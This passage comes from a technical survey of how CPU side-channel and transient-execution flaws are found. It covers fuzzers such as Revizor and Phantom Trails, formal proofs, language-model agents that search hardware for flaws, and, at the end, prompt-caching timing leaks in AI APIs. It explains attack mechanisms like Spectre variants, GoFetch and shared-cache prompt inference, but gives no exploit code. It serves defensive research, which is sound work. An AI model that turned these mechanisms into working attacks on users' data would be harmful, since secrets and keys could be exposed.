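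Geier and colleagues simulate two copies of a processor side by side with different data. They assume an attacker who can observe only how many clock cycles a program takes. They tested two open designs, Rocket, which runs instructions in order, and BOOM, a more complex processor from Berkeley that runs instructions speculatively and out of order. Their fuzzer uses feedback to favour programs that make the internal states of the two copies differ in new ways. With this feedback, it found violations in BOOM faster than unguided fuzzing did.

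### Revizor and the leakage contract

Revizor, which Microsoft and academic partners published in 2022, compares runs in this way on finished commercial chips, without knowledge of their internal design. In its first tests it rediscovered Spectre and two later groups of attacks. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks read old data left in a processor's internal buffers, and load value injection (LVI) attacks feed false values to a victim's transient instructions.

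The tool also found new variants, which Microsoft lists on its *Revizor* website. One undermined several proposed defences against Spectre. These defences relied on a write not changing the cache until the processor makes it final, but on recent Intel chips a speculative write could change the cache earlier. Another depends on a race between a speculative read and an instruction whose running time varies with its data. Whether the read happens in time can reveal that data.

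The first version was too slow to find entirely new kinds of leak. After the team made testing up to 100 times as fast, Revizor found two in 2023 that earlier manual and automated searches had missed. On both Intel and AMD chips, instructions that compare or scan strings of text could speculatively run past the end of the string. On Intel chips, 64-bit division could speculatively ignore the upper part of the divisor and briefly produce a wrong answer. Microsoft warns that this could affect cryptographic programs that use division to calculate remainders.

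Fuzzing also found divider state sampling. An attempt to divide by zero can transiently return a value that depends on an earlier division, even if one runs in a program and the other in the kernel. Linux and other operating systems had to add a patch.

In 2025 the Revizor team reported two leaks on AMD processors, which AMD calls transient scheduler attacks. In both, the processor treats a read as complete before it has the right data. One leak involves the first-level cache, which finds data by a short tag derived from the address. If the tag matches but the cache holds no valid data for that address, later instructions can briefly receive whatever is there. The other involves the queue of pending writes. If a read needs a value from a write whose data has not arrived, it can receive the data an older write left in the same queue slot.

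Both leaks can expose kernel data to an ordinary program and data from the host's control software to a virtual machine.

### Phantom Trails and unfinished designs

Fuzzing a chip's design can find flaws before manufacture, while the circuit is still cheap to change. But designs are slow to simulate, and a random program is very unlikely to carry out every step of an attack, from making the processor guess wrong to recovering the secret.

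Earlier fuzzers of this type worked around the problem with templates. IntroSpectre combines fragments of code from known attacks. SpecDoctor fills in a template that follows the stages of a known attack, and reports a flaw only when the secret has leaked through a side channel.

Phantom Trails, a 2025 fuzzer from the VUSec group in Amsterdam, instead raises an alarm as soon as a secret transiently enters a register, whether or not anything then carries it out of the processor. Nobody has to mark which data is secret. The fuzzer first runs the program on a simple simulator of the architecture and lists every memory location that the program properly reads. It treats everything else in memory as secret and runs the program again on a detailed simulation of the chip, tracking the secret data bit by bit. In the Spectre example with a list of sixteen items, the encryption key beyond the end of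 the list would count as secret, because the program never properly reads it. Because the fuzzer tracks the secret data, it also doesn't need to compare two runs with different secrets.

De Faveri Tron and colleagues tested the fuzzer on BOOM, which has five known kinds of transient leak. They ran it ten times, each time starting from a program with a single do-nothing instruction.

| Known flaw in BOOM | Average programs tried | Average time to find | Found within 24 hours |
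|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 410 | 12 seconds | 10 of 10 runs |
| Spectre v1 (range checks) | 15,000 | 10 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Spectre on returns | 56,000 | 51 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Spectre v2 (indirect branches) | 528,000 | 7.4 hours | 9 of 10 |
| Spectre v4 (reads that overtake earlier writes) | 853,000 | 11.3 hours | 9 of 10 |

The fuzzer therefore usually finds all five in a day, but a single day's run can miss one. The time this took also varied widely, and for Spectre v2 the standard deviation was larger than the average.

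Phantom Trails also found a previously unreported flaw, Spectre-LoopPredictor. BOOM has an ordinary branch predictor and a second one that recognises loops and predicts when they will end. Once the loop predictor is confident enough, it reverses the ordinary predictor's guess. However, it can confuse two nearby instructions. Repeated wrong predictions for one of them raise its confidence, and it then reverses a correct prediction for the other. An attacker can therefore cause a branch to be mispredicted without controlling that branch, so a tool that checks programs only for attacker-controlled branches would miss the danger. BOOM's maintainers acknowledged the problem. The failure is emergent because each predictor is allowed to be wrong, and only their interaction lets an attacker cause this misprediction.

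The generator was only partly random, because it favoured registers that earlier instructions had used, valid memory addresses and properly formed calls to routines. Without these preferences, a seven-day run found none of the five known flaws. The type of feedback made much less difference. On average, the team found all five flaws sooner with a standard measure borrowed from software fuzzing than with a more elaborate one that tracked how far secret data had spread through the chip.

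Processor size is likely to be a problem for commercial use. Tracking secret data made a simulation of a medium-sized BOOM about a third slower. On a larger BOOM, which is still smaller than commercial processors, simulation with tracking took more than three times as long as an ordinary simulation, and fuzzing speed fell by about 85%.

### TREVEX, Fuzzilicon and Zenbleed

*TREVEX* (2026) describes a fuzzer for finished chips that needs neither the chip's design, which outsiders rarely have for commercial chips, nor a contract, which takes work to write. The fuzzer looks for any unexpected transient flow of data from one program or protection level to another. Its developers tested 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. They reproduced known flaws on the affected chips and found some that were missing from the manufacturers' documentation.

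Their main discovery was floating point divider state sampling, or FP-DSS, in which AMD processors from the first two Zen generations leak data left over in the unit that divides fractional numbers. According to the paper, an ordinary program or even a malicious website could use the flaw to obtain data from the operating system. AMD (2026) rated its severity 2.0 out of 10 and considers the practical risk limited, because the leak exposes only certain data and privileged software seldom uses floating-point arithmetic. These assessments are compatible because the paper shows what data an attacker can reach, while AMD estimates how often that data will be valuable.

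Intel processors carry out some complicated instructions by running microcode, which is normally hidden from outsiders. In *Fuzzilicon*, Lenzen, Rostami and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered Intel's microcode update mechanism and used it to record which parts of the microcode each test program reached. On Goldmont, a low-power Intel design, they made five significant findings, including two previously unknown speculation flaws in the microcode. The fuzzer also rediscovered µSpectre, a group of flaws that researchers had already found by hand.

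Fuzzilicon reached 16.27% of the microcode locations it could monitor, leaving more than four-fifths of them untested. There are no earlier published figures to compare this with. Even full coverage would not rule out a leak, because a flaw may appear only when instructions run in a particular combination.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, used a much simpler oracle to find Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 chips that he published in 2023. He fuzzed the chips with random programs and compared each program with a second version that made the processor finish each step before starting the next. Both versions should have ended with the same register values, but sometimes they didn't, because a register could end up holding another program's data. This broke the processor's architectural specification, so Zenbleed was an ordinary defect, and comparing final results was enough to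 reveal it.

#### Fuzzing memory chips

The oracle for Rowhammer is also simple. A fuzzer writes known data to memory, accesses some rows repeatedly, and checks whether any bit has changed. The generator is harder to design because it has to get past Target Row Refresh, the defence inside the memory chip. In 2020 a fuzzer called TRRespass flipped bits on 13 of 42 modules of DDR4, the standard before DDR5. A later fuzzer, Blacksmith, flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested. The two teams used different sets of modules, but the results suggest many of the modules on which TRRespass found no flips were also vulnerable.

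### Do fuzzers find only relatives of known attacks?

Critics of template-based fuzzers say these tools find only attacks similar to the ones their designers started from. One example is Transynther, a fuzzer that makes random changes to Meltdown attacks and found a previously unknown leak called Medusa. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) argue in *μRL* that Transynther could find Medusa because it was only a few changes away from Meltdown. De Faveri Tron and colleagues make the same criticism of IntroSpectre and SpecDoctor.

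Sorting the discoveries into new kinds of leak and variants of known ones gives a rough test of this criticism. The table below counts a leak as a new kind if it comes from a mechanism that no earlier attack had exploited. A leak counts as a variant if it triggers a known mechanism in a new way, or if it comes from a known mechanism in a neighbouring part of the chip.

| Fuzzer | Rediscovered | New variants | New kinds |
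|---|---|---|---|
| Transynther | Meltdown attacks | Medusa | None |
| Revizor | Spectre, MDS, LVI | Spectre through early writes, the race with a slow instruction, and others | String comparison, 64-bit division, divider state sampling, transient scheduler attacks |
| Phantom Trails | Five flaws in BOOM | Spectre-LoopPredictor | None |
| TREVEX | Known flaws on affected chips | FP-DSS and a variant of floating point value injection | None |
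| Fuzzilicon | µSpectre | Two speculation flaws in microcode | None |
| Ormandy's fuzzer | None | None | Zenbleed |
| TRRespass and Blacksmith | Rowhammer | Bit flips despite Target Row Refresh | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. The TREVEX paper calls FP-DSS a novel attack, but it closely resembles the leak that Revizor had already found in a different division unit. AMD disputed whether the paper's other find was new. The researchers first reported it as a new flaw because it did not need the extremely small numbers that triggered a known AMD flaw called floating point value injection. AMD replied that its description of the known flaw had never required such numbers and so already covered the new report.

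The charge is fairly accurate for the tools that stay closest to earlier attacks. Transynther found a relative of Meltdown. TREVEX uses no fixed template, but its techniques draw on earlier attacks, and its main finds are also relatives of them. Revizor's random programs have produced most of the new kinds. But Revizor has also had several years of development and extensive testing on commercial chips, so its lack of templates may not be the only reason for its success.

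The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in which de Faveri Tron and colleagues removed parts of SpecDoctor. The full version had needed 34.7 hours of computing time to find Meltdown on a small version of BOOM and 26.9 hours to find Spectre v1. Phantom Trails typically took nine seconds to find Meltdown and about five minutes to find Spectre v1. When the researchers switched off the stage in which SpecDoctor must send the secret out through a side channel, it produced candidates for Spectre v1 in three minutes, faster than Phantom Trails, but took two hours for Meltdown. When they also removed two of its ready-made code fragments, it took 11 minutes for Spectre v1 and did not find Meltdown within eight hours in any run.

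Templates evidently help a fuzzer find the flaws they describe. For Spectre v1, though, most of SpecDoctor's delay came from its demanding oracle. A less demanding oracle lets the designers do without templates, which is the main argument for Phantom Trails.

The experiment does not show that template-free fuzzers find more new kinds of flaw. Phantom Trails has found one new variant, on one open processor. Its oracle also relies on a good deal of knowledge about earlier attacks, since it looks for data that a program reads transiently and should never have read. De Faveri Tron and colleagues exclude flaws that don't involve transient execution, such as PortSmash and GoFetch. They explain that the tool could detect further leaks from buffers inside the processor, but someone first has to mark each buffer as a source of secrets. They tested this by adding a known Intel flaw to BOOM, and the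 extended detector caught it.

A fuzzer tries only the programs its template allows and detects only the failures its oracle can recognise. All the fuzzers here that detect transient leaks date from after 2018, when researchers already knew that discarded work could reveal secrets, and none has found anything as unexpected as Spectre.

### Machine learning and language models

Tol and colleagues tried to improve the search with reinforcement learning. Their system, μRL, chooses instructions, runs them on a real processor and receives a reward based on what happens, so it gradually learns to prefer sequences that are more likely to leak. An earlier search method tested different groups of instructions separately, on the assumption that they do not affect one another. μRL combined the groups and found new ways of causing transient leaks on two Intel designs, Skylake-X and Raptor Lake. These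 results, which the researchers describe as initial, are a good argument against testing instruction groups in isolation.

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026) noted that nobody had systematically studied the use of language models to discover side channels. The month before, Intel had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing to look for flaws with the Claude Mythos Preview model, as Manoharan (2026) announced in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*. Arteris, which sells chip technology, reported in *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* around mid-2026 that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a flaw of the Spectre or Meltdown class, or one in the firmware that starts a computer.

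The statement about firmware is now out of date. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that models at the two companies independently found a critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The flaw lets an attacker run code on a machine that is starting up over a network. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) dates the code to April 2008. Maintainers had revised it four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The flaw went undiscovered for about as long as Spectre did, but it is an ordinary software defect that corrupts memory.

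#### Flaws in security chips

Language models have also found flaws in hardware designs. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to examine three open-source root-of-trust projects. A root of trust is the chip, or part of a chip, that checks a computer's software before it starts. Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security flaws. Most were in firmware, but five were in the hardware design of OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks. The scan of that design covered 23,500 lines of hardware code and cost about $146. The 64 findings may include duplicates, because 37 of them come from repeated scans of the same firmware.

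The agents faced an oracle problem too. In one earlier case, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to give them. Nothing crashed, and the code looks wrong only to someone who knows which senders the designers trusted. Conversely, some code that looks pointless is deliberate. OpenTitan checks certain values twice so that an attacker who makes the chip skip one check, for example by disturbing its power supply, still has to get past the other.

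MJOLNIR therefore gives every agent a short description of what the project must protect and from whom. One group of agents looks for possible flaws, a sceptical reviewer rejects the weak ones, and another agent writes a test that has to trigger each remaining flaw in the unmodified code. On one firmware target, all 24 findings that survived this process with the Gemini 3.8 Flash model were real. When single agents used the same model, between 67% and 79% of their findings were real.

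The process also missed many flaws. The researchers tested it on 34 flaws that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Seven of the 34 concerned extra protection, such as against side channels, and none of those seven passed review with either model. With Flash, the reviewers wrongly rejected 8 of the 18 known flaws that other agents had found. Results also varied between runs. Five Flash scans reported 25 separate issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan.

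When more than one maintainer judged whether the same 56 findings were flaws, they agreed only about half the time. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a problem directly, and another to whether a required protection was missing. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) reports a separate test in which a language model described intended behaviour as insecure in hardware modules with no known weakness.

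#### Agents that measure processors

None of this work has yet produced a public example of a language model discovering a new class of transient leak. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details of the five hardware flaws until the projects have fixed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involves a side channel.

Language models can, however, do some of the groundwork that slowed human researchers, such as the experiments Jann Horn's team ran on Intel's branch predictor. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave such tasks to a group of AI agents, which design an experiment, write the test program, run it on the processor and interpret the measurements. The 26 tasks cover properties that matter for Spectre, such as how many entries a predictor holds and whether training it in one program affects its predictions in another.

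On the C910, a commercial RISC-V chip, the researchers could independently check the answers to 16 tasks. They made five attempts at each task, and 81.3% were right. At least one attempt succeeded on 15 of the 16 tasks. On a simulated processor, where they changed the hidden settings between tests, 83% of attempts were right, and at least one attempt succeeded on each of the 20 tasks they could score.

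In early trials, the agent that interpreted the data sometimes settled on an explanation without the measurements needed to rule out others. Lyu and colleagues now make the system record its competing explanations, and what each predicts, before it runs an experiment. If the results fit more than one explanation, it has to measure again. ProcReverser identifies the conditions that an attack would need, but a researcher still has to work out whether those conditions combine into a leak.

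## What has formal modelling found, and what has it missed?

Formal modelling can cover every program a processor could run, whereas a fuzzer covers only the programs it has run. But researchers first have to state exactly what the processor must keep hidden, because an ordinary architecture does not specify this.

### What a leakage contract states

A leakage contract lists, instruction by instruction, what a processor may reveal through side channels. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a simple example that allows every multiplication to reveal its second number and every memory access to reveal its address, but nothing else.

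To check a program against this contract, a programmer steps through the program one instruction at a time, as the architecture defines it, and lists everything the contract allows the processor to reveal. This list is called the contract trace. If changing a secret changes the trace, the program is unsafe and the programmer has to rewrite it. Otherwise, the processor must keep the secret from leaking.

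When an attacker asks the earlier program for item 500 of its sixteen-item list, the range check fails and the program skips the reads that follow. The trace contains only the address where the program looked up the list's length, which doesn't depend on the encryption key, so the program is safe under the contract. A processor that doesn't speculate would satisfy the contract here, but one that speculates reads past the end of the list and uses a byte of the key as an address, which changes the cache. Two runs with different keys then have identical traces but look different to an attacker, which violates the contract.

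The general definition also compares two runs. Let *C*(*s*) be the contract trace from a starting state *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be everything an attacker can observe, clock cycle by clock cycle. A processor keeps the contract if, for any two starting states *s* and *s*′ with the same caches and predictors,

if *C*(*s*) = *C*(*s*′), then *A*(*s*) = *A*(*s*′).

The starting state includes the program itself, so a proof covers every program and every secret.

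Reineke illustrates this with a tiny processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else. The attacker can see when each instruction finishes. The processor violates a contract that lets a division reveal only the number being divided, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 gives identical contract traces but takes different times. It satisfies a contract that lets a division reveal the divisor, but that contract is looser than it needs to be. The attacker learns only whether the divisor is one of the two fast values, so a tighter contract could permit only that leak.

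Researchers usually prove such a statement by modelling two copies of the processor side by side. Most of the effort goes into finding a suitable invariant, a property of the two copies that is true at the start and stays true after any single clock cycle. If the invariant guarantees that the copies look alike to the attacker, they will look alike however long they run.

Choosing a contract is a compromise between hardware and software. Any processor can satisfy a contract that permits every leak, but that contract is useless to programmers. Some newer contracts include the wrong path in the trace, so that a speculating processor can satisfy them. Programmers then have to protect secrets even on paths that the processor runs speculatively and discards.

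### CheckMate's search for a known pattern

Before Spectre was announced, Caroline Trippel and Margaret Martonosi of Princeton and Daniel Lustig of Nvidia had started work on a tool that could find it. Their earlier tools checked the order in which reads and writes take effect inside a processor. Errors in that order resemble security flaws because both come from hardware events that overlap in an unfortunate way. *Security Verification via Automatic Hardware-Aware Exploit Synthesis* (Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi, 2019) describes the resulting tool, CheckMate.

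The user gives CheckMate a simplified description of a processor and a pattern of events that marks an attack, such as a known way of reading the cache. CheckMate represents each candidate run of the processor as a graph. The points are events, such as data entering a cache, and an arrow from one event to another means the first happens earlier. If the arrows form a loop, the run is impossible, because an event would have to happen before itself. CheckMate searches for graphs that contain the pattern and have no loop, and turns each into a short test program.

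When the tool described in the 2018 paper *CheckMate* was given one established method of reading the cache as its pattern, it produced programs representing Spectre and Meltdown, which depend on data entering a cache. With another method, it produced two new variants, SpectrePrime and MeltdownPrime, which involve two processor cores. When one core is about to change some data, the others discard their copies so that they don't use an old value. The paper explains that a core can cause this speculatively, and the copies are then gone even if the processor cancels the change. The new variants depend on this removal of data from a cache.

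CheckMate found these variants after the class of attack was known, and it is unclear whether it could have found Spectre first. The cache-reading method it needed had been public since 2014, and it modelled a simple five-stage processor, producing its first result in minutes. But the model also had to include speculation, caches and a permission check that comes after execution. Anyone who thought to include all three in a security model was already close to discovering the flaws. A manufacturer with such a tool could plausibly have found both flaws if it had chosen to examine features it considered safe.

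The search is also limited to programs up to a size that the user sets, and the simplified model can include attacks that wouldn't work on any real chip. In one of the predicted variants, a processor speculatively flushes data from the cache. Trippel and colleagues had not observed this variant on any real hardware.

### Orc and unique program execution checking

CheckMate's users have to describe an attack before the tool can search for it. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) criticises this kind of tool because somebody must still reason like an attacker. The paper's method, UPEC, needs only the design and the location of the protected memory.

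UPEC makes two copies of the design that are identical except for a secret in protected memory. A commercial proof tool then looks for any way the copies could come to differ. If the difference reaches only internal circuitry that programs can't read, the engineer gets a warning to investigate. If it changes the contents of a register, or when they change, the design leaks the secret.

The researchers applied UPEC to RocketChip, an open design that runs instructions in order. When the secret was only in main memory, they proved the design secure with 35 minutes of computing and five hours of human work. The proof was harder when the cache also held a copy of the secret. The tool gave 20 warnings, and the researchers needed ten person-days to show that none led to a leak.

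They then changed 17 of the design's roughly 250,000 lines so that data could bypass a buffer in the cache. The processor became faster and still passed all the standard tests, but the change also created a leak, which they named Orc. A read sometimes has to wait for an earlier write to finish, and in the altered design a secret can determine whether the read waits. UPEC exposed the leak in three minutes. Another small change produced a leak similar to Meltdown, which UPEC found in 18 minutes.

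Fadiheh and colleagues credit UPEC with discovering the Orc attack, and *Spotting Hacks Automatically, Before the Hackers Do*, a 2019 press release from TU Kaiserslautern, calls Orc the first unanticipated attack that software discovered on its own. That description is rather generous, because the original RocketChip did not have the flaw. The researchers also could not say whether any chip on the market had it, because they lacked the manufacturers' designs.

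UPEC came after Spectre and Meltdown, so its developers already knew that discarded work could leak secrets. Orc was new because it needed neither out-of-order execution nor a wrong branch prediction, so it could work on simple processors that many people had thought were safe. It is also a good example of an emergent failure, since the faster cache passed every functional test.

UPEC found one real fault in the original RocketChip. Software can lock a range of protected memory until the computer restarts, but privileged software could still move the start of a locked range. The architecture forbids this, so it was an ordinary defect, and the developers have since corrected it.

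### Pandora's Box and a prediction about prefetchers

Some of the most useful modelling involved no automated proof. In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021) took published proposals for making processors faster and worked out what data each would reveal if a manufacturer built it. They expected designers to turn to these old ideas as transistors became harder to shrink.

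"Opening Pandora's Box" lists, for each proposed hardware optimisation it studies, what the optimisation depends on and which of its outcomes an outsider could tell apart. For example, a "silent store" skips a write if memory already holds the value to be written. An attacker who can detect the skipped write learns that the two values were equal.

The study covered seven kinds of optimisation, and all of them undermined constant-time programming, the usual way to protect cryptographic code. Programmers who use it never let a secret determine which branch a program takes or which address it uses, and they keep secrets out of instructions whose running time depends on their inputs. If a processor used all seven optimisations, no value that a program calculates or stores would be safe.

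The most serious warning concerned data memory-dependent prefetchers. A prefetcher is a circuit that fetches data into the cache before a program requests it. Ordinary prefetchers predict what to fetch from the addresses a program has already used. The newer kind also examines the data, and if a value looks like an address, it may fetch whatever is stored there. If that value is a secret, or depends on one, the fetch can reveal the secret. The program never has to use the secret, even speculatively, so defences that restrict speculation do not stop the leak.

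#### From Augury to GoFetch

Some of the same researchers then looked for a commercial chip with such a prefetcher. They turned to Apple's M1 and A14, according to the website for their paper *Augury*, after the technology site AnandTech reported signs of unusual "memory magic" in Apple's designs. *Augury* (Sanchez Vicarte et al., 2022) confirmed that the prefetcher existed and could leak data that the processor core had never read. This first attack revealed only addresses, and only those stored just past the end of a list of other addresses.

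Barthe and colleagues then described the Augury behaviour mathematically and found a worse problem, that constant-time cryptographic code would leak under it, according to *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, *GoFetch: Breaking Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations Using Data Memory-Dependent Prefetchers* reported an attack that showed this on real chips, extracting keys from two widely used cryptographic programs and from two newer schemes, Kyber and Dilithium. The attacker had to make something resembling an address appear in the victim's memory only for certain values of the secret, because Apple's prefetcher accepts only values that meet fairly strict conditions.

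This is the clearest example among these cases of analysis coming before discovery. The 2021 study described the danger a year before anyone found such a prefetcher in a commercial chip, and three years before anyone used one to steal keys. But Apple had released the M1 in November 2020, so the warning came too late to change it. In 2021 Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues thought it likely that some of these optimisations were already in use.

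#### Two prefetchers together

The GoFetch team also saw behaviour that its own model could not explain. When a program read through an array of random numbers, Apple's prefetcher followed addresses stored after the end of the array. Sprengers and colleagues suspect that an ordinary prefetcher fetched data from beyond the array and the newer one then examined it. If they are right, this is another emergent failure. Either way, outsiders have to infer the mechanism of a secret commercial design from measurements, so their models of it can be very uncertain.

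Data can also reach the prefetcher indirectly, when it lies next to something the program asked for or when the processor fetches it after a wrong guess. Sprengers and colleagues built several such prefetchers into an open research processor. They found that the most promising existing defence, switching the prefetchers off selectively, failed to stop whole classes of leak.

The researchers' own design, SecDMP, requires programmers to mark secrets in memory and stops the prefetcher from acting on marked data. They proved that, in their model, a processor with SecDMP leaks nothing more than the same processor without the prefetcher. SecDMP increased chip area by 0.5% and slowed test programs by 0.36% on average. A processor already vulnerable to Spectre would stay vulnerable with SecDMP, so the researchers also combined it with a separate defence against speculation leaks.

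### What the proofs left out

Programmers had formal tools for checking cryptographic code before Spectre. One of them, ct-verif, proved that a program followed the constant-time rules by comparing two copies of it. Reineke points out that these rules amount to a leakage contract, and that the 2018 attacks showed modern processors violated it. The proofs were still valid, but they no longer guaranteed that secrets were safe. Researchers extended the rules to cover speculation, but the new prefetchers still leaked secrets from code that followed the extended rules.

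The best-known proof affected by this problem is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, its developers proved that its code behaves as its specification requires. They explicitly assumed that the hardware works correctly. Processors vulnerable to Spectre and Meltdown satisfied that assumption as most people understood it. A 2013 proof showed that seL4 can keep information from flowing between separate programs, but it did not cover leaks through timing. The attacks therefore contradicted neither theorem, but they showed that a computer running a proven kernel could still leak a key.

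The seL4 developers added an option, similar to KAISER, to block Meltdown. They also wanted the kernel to make guarantees about timing. In 2019 Gernot Heiser, one of their leaders, and several colleagues proposed "time protection", in which the kernel divides shared caches between programs, clears any other traces a program leaves when it switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time.

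Heiser and two of the other seL4 researchers argued that this could be proved without knowing how long any instruction takes. The proof would only need to show that the kernel divides or clears every piece of hardware state that could affect timing. But the hardware has to provide a way to clear that state, and Heiser, Ge and Yarom had found in 2016 tests that recent Intel chips did not always provide one. Time protection also separates whole programs, so it would not help a browser that runs an attacker's code in the same program as the victim's data.

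Timing had been harder to model formally for decades. At the National Academies workshop, Steven Lipner of the industry group SAFECode recalled that in the 1980s people used formal verification to rule out storage channels, which pass information through stored data, but searched for timing channels in a more ad hoc way.

### How large a processor can researchers verify?

Current proof methods work on small processors. The table combines the designs that Reineke surveys with the RocketChip result.

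| Design | Type | What researchers have established |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex | Small and simple | Proof that each keeps a leakage contract |
| A simple research processor | Out of order | Proof that it keeps a leakage contract |
| RocketChip | In order, about 250,000 lines | Proof that a protected secret cannot affect an ordinary program |
| BOOM | Out of order, with speculation | Proof that certain instructions are safe to use on secrets |
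| CVA6 | Larger open design that can run Linux | A contract inferred from tests, without a proof |

The BOOM result is less useful than it looks because the method behind it, which sorts instructions into safe and unsafe, treats every branch and memory access as unsafe, even those that involve only public data. Few useful programs could do without branches and memory accesses. The contract for CVA6 may be incomplete because the researchers derived it from a finite number of runs.

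Outsiders cannot verify commercial processors because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks the manufacturers probably couldn't verify them either with current methods, which scale poorly and sometimes need an expert to annotate the design by hand. Designing a processor from the start to satisfy a contract might be easier, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this for a complex, fast chip.

Intel and Arm do make a narrower promise. Each has a mode in which the running time of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process, which helps programmers protect cryptographic code. These promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and turning them into exact leakage contracts is still an open problem.

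### Do cheaper proofs help?

Language models have begun to reduce the effort needed to prove properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In this joint project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

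Such proofs work well on ordinary defects. The 18-year-old flaw in EDK II corrupted memory, and people have long known how to specify that a program must not corrupt memory. The obstacle was the effort of proving it for so much code.

But a proof of memory safety would not have exposed Spectre. The program with sixteen items is memory-safe because, by the rules of the architecture, it never reads past the end of its list. Claude could prove this correctly, and an attacker could still steal the key. Proofs that took less work would only certify more programs with the same vulnerability.

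By 2018, however, the property to prove was mostly known. Noninterference, the rule that secrets must not affect what an outsider sees, dates from 1982. UPEC applies a version of that rule, and it exposed the Orc attack without being given a description of it. Earlier proofs lacked a model that included caches, discarded instructions and time. Somebody had to decide that these details mattered and then make the proof manageable with all of them included.

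Proofs that take less human effort could help considerably with the second task. Much of the effort in verifying processors goes into finding invariants and deciding whether warnings are harmless, as in the ten person-days that RocketChip took. If AI systems can do that work, engineers could check a detailed model of the whole chip instead of leaving out the parts that seem irrelevant. They could also repeat the proof after every change, which would have caught the 17-line change behind Orc. The 123 libraries are only indirect evidence for this, because the libraries are software and their proofs concern different properties.

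Deciding how much a chip may leak is harder to automate. Strict noninterference usually slows a chip too much, so engineers need a contract that permits some leaks. LeaSyn, a recent tool, can generate such contracts for open processors and prove that they cover every leak visible to the modelled attacker. But people must first give it a list of the kinds of information that instructions might reveal, a step that Reineke says relies on human intuition.

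Ernie Brickell, who led Intel's security reviews, told the workshop that hardware should become more secure over time as researchers publish attacks and manufacturers design against them. Cryptographers had gone through many such cycles before the leading candidates for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s resisted every known attack, and 20 years later nobody had found a significant new weakness in them. Processors may take longer to become secure because manufacturers keep adding optimisations. Apple, for example, added the data memory-dependent prefetcher to its chips after Spectre had made the industry look for leaks.

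## Do caching and speculation leak again in AI services?

Companies that run language models also keep adding optimisations, and two of the main ones are again caching and speculation. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a pass through the whole model, so answers are slow and expensive. Services therefore store calculations for the beginnings of prompts, let a small model draft tokens for a large one to check, and process many users' requests together.

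Designers intend caching and speculation to leave the model's answers essentially unchanged, so a test that compares answers with and without them would find nothing wrong, just as tests of a processor's registers found nothing wrong with speculative execution. Most of the leaks are in how long an answer takes and how large its encrypted messages are.

### Stored prompts

Before a model answers, it calculates a set of numbers for each token of the prompt, which it uses to generate its answer. In almost all chat models, a token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same page of instructions, the numbers for that page are therefore the same, and a service can store and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that in long agent tasks, prompt caching cut costs by 78.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 45.9%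 with GPT-4o. The first token also arrived 22.9% and 30.9% sooner, respectively.

If customers share a cache, that faster first token leaks information about their prompts. Getting a quick response to a prompt you have never sent suggests that somebody else sent one with the same beginning.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a long string of random letters. Another account then sent a string with the same beginning and measured how long the first token took to arrive. For comparison, the researchers timed fresh random strings, which could not be in any cache. Without caching, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100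 million times.

They found caching at eight companies. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model used a cache shared by all customers. Each test cost less than nine dollars.

An attacker could learn fairly little. In the audit, Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about the beginning of somebody's prompt, but they could not read an unknown prompt token by token. They couldn't reliably detect the time saved by one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess prevented any later match. Each test also put the attacker's own guess into the cache, which interfered with the next test.

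The audit's timings revealed that in one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. OpenAI had not published this, but the timings showed that the service reused the beginnings of texts, which works only with this design. The model's output also changed very slightly when the service used the cache, perhaps because it stored the cached numbers less precisely.

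Gu and colleagues told the companies about the leaks in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its leak before the paper came out.

### Gateways that bring the leak back

The repair relied on the people in each organisation trusting one another. But many customers buy access through a gateway, a company that forwards their requests to various providers and pays the bills. If the gateway uses its own account with a provider, all its customers look like one organisation to that provider.

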